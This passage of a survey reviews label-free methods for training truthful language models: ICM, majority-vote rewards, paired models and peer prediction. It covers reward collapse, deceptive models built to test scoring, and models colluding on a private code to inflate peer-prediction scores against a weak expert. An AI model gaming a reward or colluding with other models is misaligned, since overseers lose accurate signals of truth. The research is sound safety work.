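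The TruthfulQA figure may be too high. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that the consistency rule for this benchmark uses information from the answer key. Two answers to a question must get the same label if, and only if, the key gives them the same label. For a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, the key marks a group of answers as false. The rule then allows only "all true" or "all false" for that group, so if a model recognises one absurd answer as false, the rule makes it label the rest correctly too. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had suspected a leak because their results looked too good, and they reran the method on a copy of the data without labels, but this wouldn't have helped if the copy still showed which answers belonged together.

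To test whether coherence makes ICM's labels useful, the researchers took correct labels and randomly changed some until the set was only as accurate as ICM's. Models trained on these labels did substantially worse than models trained on ICM's. Shrivastava and colleagues found a simpler explanation for part of ICM's success, at least on Alpaca. Showing the model a single example with a random label brought it within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. The model could already judge the replies and mainly needed to see the format of the task. The labels mattered more on GSM8K, where the model reached about 61% with random labels and 68% with correct ones.

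### Better than human labellers at one task

People can already judge school maths and common misconceptions, so those tests don't show whether ICM works where human labels fail. The blog-post task was meant to test this. Each example has two posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the model has to pick the one more likely to be by the man. Five annotators were right on an estimated 60% of the test examples, compared with 80% for the model trained with ICM. The same annotators' labels on 48 training examples were only 53.8% accurate, so the model learned little from them.

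The human figure rests on 100 test examples, so it could easily be off by ten points. The paper also understates the model's accuracy without examples. Shrivastava and colleagues measured it at about 75%, compared with about 65% in the original experiment, possibly because a stray space at the end of the original prompts lowered its accuracy. The experiment does show that ICM can bring out an ability that its users lack. But people have no strong shared misconception about which of two unknown bloggers is a man, so the model had no popular wrong answer to choose.

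### An assistant without human preference labels

In the most ambitious experiment, the researchers trained a chat assistant from the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4. The sample conversations were too long for hundreds to fit in one prompt, so they used a different form of ICM. This version splits the examples into groups, trains a copy of the model on all but one, and uses that copy to relabel the remaining group. Where labels contradict each other, it keeps the one with the highest confidence.

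The researchers wrote the criterion "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B", and ICM used it to label 5,000 pairs of outputs. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained the assistant against it for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on the company's own human labels.

The two assistants got similar scores on average. The one trained with ICM was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and coding, and on chat it learned about 2.5 times as fast. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a 2025 post on the first version of the work, used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that the assistant trained without human labels did better than its counterpart.

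Nobody checked whether the assistants' answers were true. A third reward model, based on Claude Opus 4, scored them, so the results show only how highly that model rated each assistant's answers. Using ICM also does not remove the incentive to please a grader, because the assistant's reward still depends on how a model scores its answers.

### Poems about the sun

The researchers also designed a task that ICM was sure to fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". The poem with "sun" in it was always the right answer, but the only question in the prompt was which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing.

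ICM can only find concepts that are *salient* to the model, meaning those it readily uses to predict labels for the task. Here the most salient concept was presumably the model's own concept of a good poem. Labels based on it could have been highly coherent but unrelated to the person's taste. Without the correct labels, the person could not have detected the failure from the score.

This limitation is harmless for facts that the model knows and uses readily. It matters much more if something that resembles truth, such as what most people believe, is more salient than truth.

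### Coherence as compression

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log-probability of the whole set, which a model can compute one answer at a time:

$$\chi = \sum_{n} \log_2 P\big(a_n \mid s_n,\ \text{earlier answers}\big)$$

Here $a_n$ is the answer to question $s_n$. The model predicts each answer only from earlier answers, whereas mutual predictability, the measure in ICM, also uses later ones. The researchers argue that the two measures roughly agree when there are many questions, because a few more examples then hardly change the model's predictions.

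The most coherent set of answers doesn't necessarily contain the most likely answer to each question. In the paper's example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% put mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, and are split equally among those four combinations. Mayonnaise is the least popular choice for each food, at 30% against 35% for each alternative, but mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, at 30% against 17.5% for each other combination.

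A likelier set of answers also takes fewer bits to write down in a code based on the model's probabilities. The mayonnaise pair takes 1.74 bits, and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51. Preferring coherent answers is therefore a form of *regularisation*, the practice of penalising complicated explanations so that a learner doesn't simply memorise its examples. Qiu and colleagues prove that if $N$ randomly chosen questions have correct labels, then with probability $1-\delta$, every set of answers satisfies

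$$\big|\text{accuracy on all questions} - \text{accuracy on the } N \text{ questions}\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 correct labels and 95% confidence, the difference is at most 15 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 20 bits, and 32 points for one that takes 100 bits.

This bound requires correct labels, and ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues reply that the pretrained model already contains the supervision because it learned from a huge amount of text. They conjecture that maximising coherence under such a model amounts to also fitting the examples in that text, but they support this only with a heuristic argument.

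In their main theorem, the guarantee is strongest when coherence is measured with a model whose probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the natural choice because it has seen the most data. But the theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy in very unlucky cases. The researchers note that another kind of regularisation could still do better in ordinary cases, but they haven't compared the two.

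The theory allows for a result the paper calls "coherent-but-false". The guarantee is meaningful only if the true set of answers takes fewer bits than an average set drawn from the model. The true answers must fit together unusually well as measured by the model, though each one need not be the most likely answer to its question. A pretrained model has learned what people write, so if people often repeat a false belief and draw consistent conclusions from it, the false answers can take very few bits.

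Qiu and colleagues think that most false belief systems would lose, because they contradict much of what the model has read. They also argue that people have historically exposed false ideologies by finding that these ideologies conflict with new observations. ICM makes no new observations while it labels, so it can only use conflicts already visible in the model's training text.

Coherence helped in one of the paper's experiments but gave no useful result in another. In the first, GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions to hard maths problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A very small model (0.6 billion parameters) rated the deceptive solutions as more probable when it judged them one at a time. When it instead measured how much related solutions helped predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. GPT-5 deceived only because it was instructed to, so a model that had learned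 to fool this test might be better at getting deceptive solutions past it.

In the other experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answered 12 science questions and 4 emotional ones, each time with its other answers in view. Over 2,048 rounds, the science answers took on the style of the emotional ones, until one described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation" to explore biochemistry. The researchers say they picked a set-up where the effect was especially clear. The experiment concerned style, not accuracy, but it shows that answers can become more alike for reasons unrelated to the questions.

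### A professor's answer and a politician's party

Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods on data where truth isn't the most obvious pattern. They did not run ICM, which is slow and hard to reproduce. Each step of ICM recomputes a probability for every label so far, so the work grows with the square of the number of claims. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four large GPUs to label 256 claims with the 70B model. They also had trouble with the official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished.

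Canavan and colleagues used *bootstrapping* instead of ICM. The model labels some claims without any examples, then repeatedly uses its own labels as examples for labelling more. Shrivastava and colleagues had found this often works about as well as ICM, with a fraction of the compute. But bootstrapping doesn't score the whole set of labels or reject changes that make it worse, so its failures are only indirect evidence about ICM. Canavan and colleagues also tested CCS, its principal-component variant and several other probes.

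In these tests, the professor's opinion cut most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. The model had to say which of two solutions to a maths problem was more correct, and the professor agreed with one of them at random. Less meaningful distractions did less harm. Adding extra exclamation and question marks to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and putting one solution into the past or future tense changed most by less than two. The researchers attribute this difference to a professor's opinion being more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar.

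A second dataset, LIAR, contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for whether it is factually correct and another for whether it leans left or right, and the two labels are uncorrelated. With a prompt about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the factual ones, as they should. Almost every method's answers still matched the leaning labels better when the prompt was about factual correctness, and the only exceptions were combinations of many principal-component probes.

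This result is more troubling than the one with the professor because nobody added the distraction. Real political statements differ in their leaning, and the model apparently detects that more readily than whether they are true. Stating the question clearly didn't solve the problem here, though it sometimes does. When the prompt asked about sexual content in a set of online comments, most methods still detected toxicity, but bootstrapping detected sexual content.

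### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

The usual benchmarks contain similar numbers of true and false claims, but people who need a label-free method can't check whether their own data are similarly balanced. They may be looking for a rare failure among thousands of harmless cases.

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in a set of maths problems from 0% to 100%. CCS and the principal-component variant did much worse when every solution was correct, but as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong. Normalisation should have removed the information about truth in both cases, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

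They also used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. They measured discrimination, here the chance that a method scores a safe sequence higher than a malicious one, so guessing gets 0.5. When the training set was 99% or 100% safe, no method that learned from it got above 0.75. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a post on the same experiments, reports that the methods did poorly even on balanced data, partly because of features such as answer length.

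Some questions have no factual answer, and a good method should then be unsure. To test this, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political claims, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. Correct solutions should get high scores, wrong ones low scores, and political claims something in between. The researchers measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the maths:

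$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{maths scores})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{all scores})}$$

Both kinds of claim have equal weight in the total. If their scores have the same average, the result is 50% when they spread equally widely and 96% when the political scores spread a fifth as widely as the maths scores. Several methods were good at maths, with discrimination above 0.8, but no label-free method reached 60% on this measure. When the averages are equal, a figure below 60% means that the political scores spread at least four-fifths as widely as the maths scores.

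Methods reached similar results in different ways. Some probes learned to distinguish maths from politics, regardless of whether the solutions were correct. Bootstrapping was good at maths but marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. These labels were consistent with one another because they followed a coherent political outlook, and the method gave them the same confidence as its labels for arithmetic.

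### Learning from easy questions

A few correct labels might help when a method can't distinguish truth from political leaning. People can label easy questions, in the hope that the model will apply the same standard to hard ones. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalisation*.

Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the harder tasks. When the training commands were safe ones, the probe was the best method for detecting malicious commands, because it never used that unbalanced data. Its discrimination was 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model, where CCS had reached 0.75 with balanced data. On the political statements, the probe followed political leaning, as most of the other methods did. Presumably the number comparisons had not trained it to separate truth from political leaning, because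 statements such as "51 is larger than 37" have nothing to do with politics. Training on a wider range of easy statements gave similar results in early tests on the maths problems.

The researchers then combined the two approaches. One probe minimised both the CCS loss on the hard questions and its errors on the easy ones. Other methods pooled up to 256 probes, weighting each by how well it did on the easy questions or by whether it agreed with the rest. Pooling principal components worked on the political statements but failed on the online comments. No combination was reliable across all the tests.

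Broader evidence on easy-to-hard generalisation is mixed. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that earlier researchers found training on easy questions nearly as good as training on hard ones. For a finer test, Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, based on the past results of thousands of models, then trained models on one level at a time. The gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and when the gap was large, training sometimes made a model worse.

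Kordi and colleagues' difficulty levels reflect what is hard for models, which had little to do with what people find hard. For training a truthful answerer, the important distinction is whether people can check the answers. A question might be easy for a model and impossible for its graders, so these results don't rule out success on questions people can't check, but they do show that good performance on easy questions doesn't prove it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the same point about using AI for safety research. Developers might train a model to predict the results of experiments and hope that it also learns to judge vaguer questions well, but to know whether it has, they would need a way to evaluate those judgments.

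### True labels or widespread beliefs

The same search can find the truth or a group's opinion, depending on the prompt. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses ICM to infer how different kinds of people would answer questions, and counts each group's majority answer as correct, even when it reflects a shared mistake.

When the prompt asks for the truth, widespread belief remains a strong competitor because it mostly agrees with the truth. Suppose that the two give the same labels to 950 of 1,000 claims, and that these labels are equally easy to predict either way. The other 50 claims then decide which set wins. If the model gives the popular label a 60% chance on each of them, whatever other labels are in the prompt, the popular set's mutual predictability is higher by

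$$50 \times (\ln 0.6 - \ln 0.4) \approx 20$$

ICM would choose the popular set, which contains no contradictions and is 95% accurate. The errors in that set are the systematic ones that the method was supposed to avoid.

ICM is likely to choose the true set of labels when the model has learned the facts, the prompt elicits them and no popular alternative is equally consistent. School maths meets these conditions well. The TruthfulQA result is more encouraging, because that benchmark consists of popular misconceptions and ICM did well on it even with some allowance for the leak. But people have already noticed these misconceptions and corrected them in writing, and the internet text used to train a model probably includes the corrections. For a mistake that nearly everyone still makes, the text would contain the mistake and few corrections. No experiment has tested ICM on such a mistake, and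 one would be hard to design because the researchers would have to know the right answer themselves.

Failures are also hard to notice in use. ICM's score can't reveal them because the search has already made it as high as it could. Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept that people would still have to check whether the model had understood a criterion as intended. Canavan and colleagues imagine using a label-free method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Without correct labels to test the method on, its inadequacy might stay hidden until it caused a catastrophe. Shrivastava and colleagues could tell that the accuracy of their Alpaca labels had fallen from 75% to 46% only because they had human labels to compare them with. They also couldn't fairly have stopped the search at its best point, because finding that point requires the same human labels.

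## Rewards for agreement with a majority or with other models

ICM chooses its labels before training the model on them. A simpler label-free method makes new labels at every step of training. The model answers each question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1. The best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), appeared in 2025. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL improved a 7-billion-parameter maths model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model's most common answer was right on 66.4% of the problems before training and 85.2% afterwards.

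This reward gives the answerer more direct influence over its own score than any scheme so far, because its own answers determine the label. A model that always gives the same answer gets the full reward, whether or not the answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every maths problem.

### Three votes on one question

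Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model answers it three times with probability $p$ of being right each time. The majority is right with probability

$$V(p) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Majority voting favors whichever answer the model already gives most often. If each of three answers has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. With fifteen answers, the figures are 79% and 21%.

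Training then adds to this effect. When all three answers agree, they earn the same reward, and subtracting the average leaves nothing to learn from. Only the two-to-one splits change the model. At $p = 0.6$, the right answer wins such a split 43.2% of the time and the wrong answer 28.8%, so on average training pushes towards the right answer. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives the average push on the log-odds of the right answer, which up to a constant factor is

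$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is 0.048 at 60%, zero at 50% and −0.048 at 40%. The push is always towards the model's more probable answer, and it grows until that answer's probability reaches about 79%, then weakens.

In the formula for ideal training used by Shapira and colleagues, a reward of 1 for the majority answer multiplies that answer's odds by $e^{\beta}$ in each round. If this factor is 1.5 and the model samples enough answers for its preferred one to win every vote, a model that starts at 60% right rises to 69%, then 77%, and reaches 99% after ten rounds, while one that starts at 40% falls to 31%, then 23%, and ends at 1%.

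*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem for any number of possible answers. If the majority answer stays the same from round to round and becomes more probable each time, its probability converges to 1. In the notation above, the combined probability of the other answers shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\beta}$ per round. Strictly, the steps must also not shrink too quickly, or the majority answer's probability could level off below 1. Real training takes only part of the ideal step each round, so it can be slower. Keeping the majority answer stable requires many samples. With three samples from a model that is right 60% of the time, the majority label is wrong in 35% of rounds.

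The theorem doesn't depend on which answers are true. To test a real model, He and colleagues trained a small one on 25 maths problems, one problem at a time, with a related reward for confidence. Training corrected the model's top answer on two problems and made it wrong on one that it had previously got right. On the other 22, the model became surer of the answer it had started with.

### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

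He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, the majority reward worked at least as well as rewards based on the true answers. As training went on, the majority reward kept rising while test accuracy fell, and fewer of the rewards agreed with the true answers. They tuned four training settings, and nearly every combination eventually failed. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

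Rewards for confidence failed in other ways. A reward for the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetitive text, because a model can easily predict a phrase it has just written.

Over 600 steps, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. One test used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, but the model still improved on two of the competition sets. So a model can become surer of wrong answers on a few problems while getting better at others.

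Models also collapsed at different points in training, Llama-3.1-8B by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. He and colleagues found that models that collapse later gain more from training with true answers, and they propose the step of collapse as an efficient way to choose a model. They say this needs no correct labels, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are accurate. Without the true answers, a developer couldn't measure that accuracy and would see only a rising reward.

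### When wrong votes cancel out

Wilson and colleagues argue that looking at one question at a time makes the majority reward seem worse than it is. Each training step combines updates from many questions, and all of them change the same parameters. With 64 to 128 questions per step, less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a question comes from that question's own update. In the first step of one run, 76 questions had a wrong majority label, but the combined update made true answers more likely on 82% of them.

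On this account, the harm from wrong labels depends on whether they push the model in a shared direction. If 100 errors each push by one unit, they add up to a push of about 10 units when their directions are unrelated, but 100 units when they all push the same way. The updates from correct labels do share a direction, so in a large enough batch they outweigh unrelated errors, however common these are.

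To test this, the researchers compared the updates that different rewards would produce from the same answers. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. After a correction for the random choice of questions, the cosine between the majority update and the true-answer update was within 0.02 of 1 on all five models. The researchers then corrupted the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version they flipped rewards at random, and in another they rejected the longest correct answers and accepted the shortest incorrect ones.

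| Reward | Share of rewards that were wrong | Cosine with the true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True answers, random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers, flips by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True answers, flips by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

(The correction can push an estimate slightly above 1.) Scattered and systematic label errors show the same contrast, but here it appears in the training update itself. When nearly a third of the rewards were systematically wrong, the update pointed slightly away from the truth.

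The match between majority and true rewards held at the start of training and at step 20, but training with true answers produced a more accurate model. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward, using 256 questions per step. Before training, the most common of 64 answers was right on 74.7% of the MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 77.2% with the majority reward and 84.5% with true answers. Accuracy on single answers rose almost as much with the majority reward (23.7 percentage points) as with true answers (26.2). The majority reward mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more reliably, but it also corrected some mistakes. Of 66 hard test problems where the majority answer was wrong before training, 13 had a correct majority answer afterwards, about three times as many as fresh samples alone would produce.

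These findings don't contradict the collapse, since He and colleagues also saw the two rewards perform alike early on, and twenty steps are too few to show what happens later. But Wilson and colleagues found that errors in successive steps had a small shared component (an average cosine of 0.03, against 0.001 for a random reward) and accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They expect the method to fail on widely shared misconceptions, and when training repeats the same questions until their errors add up. The evidence on repetition is less clear, because in the runs with 32 problems the model saw each problem 600 times without collapsing.

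### Many questions pulled to one answer

Ding offers an explanation for why more problems make collapse more likely. Suppose half the questions lean towards "yes" and half towards "no", and one shared parameter can shift every answer towards "yes". If "yes" happens to win a few more votes than usual, the shared parameter moves in that direction. This strengthens the "yes" majorities and weakens the "no" majorities, so the next push towards "yes" is larger. Meanwhile, each question's own parameters are making the model surer of its original answer. Once it is sure enough, the shared shift can no longer change the vote.

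The outcome depends on which process is faster. With $N$ questions, each question's own parameters get only $1/N$ of the training, while the shared parameter collects the push from all of them. More questions therefore give the shared shift more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of questions:

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln(F^*/F_0)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect, $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, $F_0$ is the push at the questions' starting confidence, and $F^*$ is the largest possible push, about 0.096. In simulations where the model began about 62% sure of each answer and $\lambda$ was 0.1, the critical number was 536. Accuracy stayed near its initial 80% below that number, but above it the reward went to 1 and accuracy fell to 50%, because every question got the same answer. Models that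 began more than 79% sure of each answer never collapsed.

Ding chose $\lambda$ freely and nobody has measured it in a large language model, so it is a coincidence that the threshold of 536 is close to the 512 problems at which He and colleagues saw collapse. The closest test used a small network that compared the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. A version built without a shared direction never collapsed, and adding one back caused collapse. Predictions about collapse, made after the network had trained briefly on correct answers but before it trained on majority votes, were right in 71% of cases. Most of the wrong ones underestimated collapse.

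Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the overall mix of answers balanced. It stopped the small network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network's answers followed a pattern that balanced "yes" and "no" but was unrelated to the task. Checking whether a model repeats one answer would therefore miss some collapses.

### Labels from another model

In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) train two models side by side and reward each for matching the other's majority answer, so neither model supplies its own label. They analyse a question with two possible answers, which the models initially answer correctly with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. If the models learn at the same rate and sample independently, both converge on the correct answer when $p_A + p_B > 1$ and on the wrong one when $p_A + p_B < 1$.

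Suppose model A starts out right 90% of the time and model B 20%. If each gives three answers, A's majority answer is right 97.2% of the time and B's 10.4%. Training therefore moves each model towards the other's majority answer. B changes faster, because A gives the same answer three times in most rounds and learns nothing from those rounds. By the paper's equations, B's accuracy initially rises almost four times as fast as A's falls, and both models end up right, whereas B would have ended up wrong if trained on its own majority answer.

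The same rule can make a correct model wrong. If A starts at 60% and B at 30%, they converge on the error, although A alone would have converged on the truth. If both models have learned the same misconception, the sum is also below 1 and the exchange does not help.

Yang and colleagues therefore looked for models with different weaknesses. When they paired models from different families, exactly one of the two was right on 29–31% of problems before training, compared with 19–25% for two copies of the same model. Across twelve training runs, pairs that disagreed more had a larger advantage over TTRL. Pairing Qwen2.5-3B with a Llama model and rewording the questions for one of them raised Qwen's average score on seven benchmarks from 42.1% to 49.3%. Using true answers as the reward gave 47.4%. In another comparison, TTRL collapsed late in training and ended about 22 percentage points behind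 the paired models on MATH-500.

The benchmarks cover maths, programming and science, which have clear standards for correct answers. On such questions, models from different families probably make many unrelated mistakes. They are less likely to disagree about a myth that appears throughout the text they were all trained on.

### Peer prediction

Rewarding matching answers works only if the answers are short enough to compare, and it penalises a model that is right when the others are wrong. *Peer prediction*, a method economists developed for getting honest answers from groups of people, instead rewards an answer for helping to predict what others will say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this method to language models and, unlike ICM, uses answers from different models.

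Several models, the participants, answer the same question. The method then assigns three roles:

1. The *source* is the participant whose answer is being scored.
2. The *target* is another participant, whose answer someone must predict.
3. The *expert* is a separate model that makes the prediction, once without the source's answer and once after reading it.

The source's score is the improvement in the prediction. With $A_s$ for the source's answer, $A_t$ for the target's and $j$ for the expert, the total is

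$$S_s = \sum_{t}\sum_{j} \big[\ln P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P_j(A_t)\big]$$

Every participant takes a turn as source and as target. The expert can earn a log score for its own predictions, which gives it a reason to report them honestly. In practice, the expert reads three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question, and computes the probability of the target's actual answer.

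Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 50% at first and 80% after reading the source's answer. The source scores $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$. If the source's answer had lowered the probability to 20%, the score would have been $\ln(0.2/0.5) = -0.92$.

To compare strategies, suppose two participants each privately think "yes" or "no". Both views are equally common, the participants agree 80% of the time, and the expert knows this. The table gives the source's average score.

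| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both report their own view | 0.19 |
| Only the source reports the opposite of its view | −0.64 |
| The source always says "yes" | −0.22 |
| Both report the opposite of their view | 0.19 |

A model loses reward if it lies alone or gives an answer that contains no information. But the two models lose nothing by lying together, because their reports still agree 80% of the time.

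### Honest answers as an equilibrium

In the main theorem, each participant has a personal answer and may report it or something else that depends on it. All participants and experts share a *prior*, meaning that they agree on how likely every combination of personal answers is. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, in which nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to change strategy. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score.

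The proof uses the fact that an honest source's expected score equals the *mutual information* between its answer and the target's, which measures how much you can learn about one from the other. Transforming an answer can only reduce this information or leave it unchanged.

A shared prior is unrealistic for models with different training data, as the researchers acknowledge. Their other theorem lets priors differ if they come from one population and their differences are bounded. It requires the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least

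$$\frac{16(I_0 + L_0)}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{I_0 + L_0}{\epsilon} + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right)$$

$I_0$ limits how strongly one answer can change the probability of another, $L_0$ limits how far priors can disagree, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers. Then, with probability $1-\delta$, nobody can gain more than $\epsilon$ by abandoning honesty while everyone else stays honest. This theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria with higher scores.

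For a multiple-choice question with four options, with $I_0 + L_0 = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to 1,000 characters, it requires more than a million of each. The bound is only a sufficient condition, so smaller groups may well behave honestly, but the theorem does not guarantee this for the main training experiment, which used four participants and one expert.

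### Tests with very small experts

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields and removed the correct answers. They first made Llama-3.1-8B untruthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Four copies of the original Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, then supplied new answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters. Training the untruthful model on 120,000 pairs of answers, one with a high peer-prediction score and one with a low score, recovered most of its lost accuracy.

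The researchers compared this with asking a language model to judge each answer's quality directly. Peer prediction with the tiny expert led to better accuracy than a judge of the same size or one with 7 billion parameters. They conclude that the score withstands optimisation pressure. However, three of the four participants were honest, and the pairs were fixed before training, so the model could not try new answers and learn which ones fooled the expert.

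They also tested whether the scores could separate honest answers from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and usually improved as this gap grew. The researchers explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror relies on the witness, so honest testimony helps a lot and false testimony does a lot of harm, while a capable juror can work out the answer alone and is little affected by either.

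The pattern isn't perfectly regular. When Qwen2.5-7B played both the honest and the deceptive participant, an expert with 0.36 billion parameters scored the honest one higher on 78.5% of questions. A 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44.3%, and a 7-billion-parameter expert on 74.1%.

Detecting instructed deception is also easier than detecting ordinary mistakes. In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues measured how well each score correlated with whether an answer was correct:

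| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The researchers point out that such correlations are low partly because correctness is all or nothing, and that averages over whole subjects correlate better. But that doesn't explain why, with the two largest experts, correct answers tended to get slightly lower scores than wrong ones. They suggest choosing an expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers. A developer would then have to hope that the best expert on those questions is also good on questions that nobody can check.

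### Errors that every participant shares

In the theorems, "honest" means that a participant reports its own answer, whether or not that answer is true. If every participant believes a misconception, reporting it counts as honest, and the theorems don't show that anyone would gain by correcting it.

A shared error can even score higher than the correct answer. Suppose three of four participants say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and one says Canberra. The expert gives "Sydney" a probability of 50% before reading a source, 80% after reading "Sydney" and 30% after reading "Canberra". For each target that says "Sydney", a source that says "Sydney" scores 0.47 and the source that correctly says "Canberra" scores −0.51. A developer who trained on the highest and lowest scores would teach the model to say "Sydney".

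This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns the average over all the answers participants might have. Qiu and colleagues argue that better-informed answers should usually win, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. An expert could learn where others will go wrong from a correct explanation that mentions the common mistake. But the expert would have to know that the other participants are likely to make that mistake, and a very small model may not know this.

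The results by subject fit this concern. Across topics in mathematics, a model's average score correlated strongly with its accuracy (0.80). The correlation was near zero in the humanities (0.02) and negative for general knowledge (−0.56). The researchers suspect that participants' priors differ less in scientific subjects. Shared misconceptions could be another cause, but the study did not test for them.

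### Collusion between similar models

The theorem considers one participant changing its strategy while the others stay honest, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover collusion. If all participants swap "yes" and "no", and the expert knows it, they earn the same score as honest participants, as in the example above. This is consistent with the proof because a reversible relabelling preserves all the information in an answer. Honest reporting therefore ties with such relabellings for the highest expected score.

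Participants could score higher by coordinating on something other than their views. Suppose both say "yes" when the question has an even number of letters and "no" otherwise, and the expert has learned that they always agree but can't count letters. The expert starts at 50% and becomes certain after reading the source, so the score is $\ln(1/0.5) = 0.69$, compared with 0.19 for honesty. The theorem doesn't cover this strategy because it applies only when reports depend solely on personal answers. The code scores higher with a weak expert, since one that could count letters would predict the target without reading the source.

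The researchers did not test deliberate codes, but they varied how many of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copies scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half of the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher when the group was evenly split, and results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The deceptive copies had instructions to invent convincing falsehoods, but no instructions to agree on the same ones. Coordinated falsehoods would be easier to predict and so should score higher.

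Qiu and colleagues also considered the objection that the score only rewards similarity to an honest majority. They repeated their tests with participants from different model families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and the advantage of weak experts remained. It also remained when the deceptive model was one that Wen and colleagues had trained with human feedback, in the question-answering experiment that Chandna and colleagues later criticised. Qiu and colleagues hope for guarantees against collusion like those of computer networks that keep working when some of their machines send false messages.

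If the participants are copies of the model in training, each update changes all of them together, so a guarantee that no participant gains by deviating alone offers little protection. A developer could add participants from other model families and keep their parameters fixed, which would make it harder for the participants to establish a private code. The added participants would still share mistakes that are common in the text that all the models are trained on.

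## The Scientist AI predictor, trained to separate claims from facts

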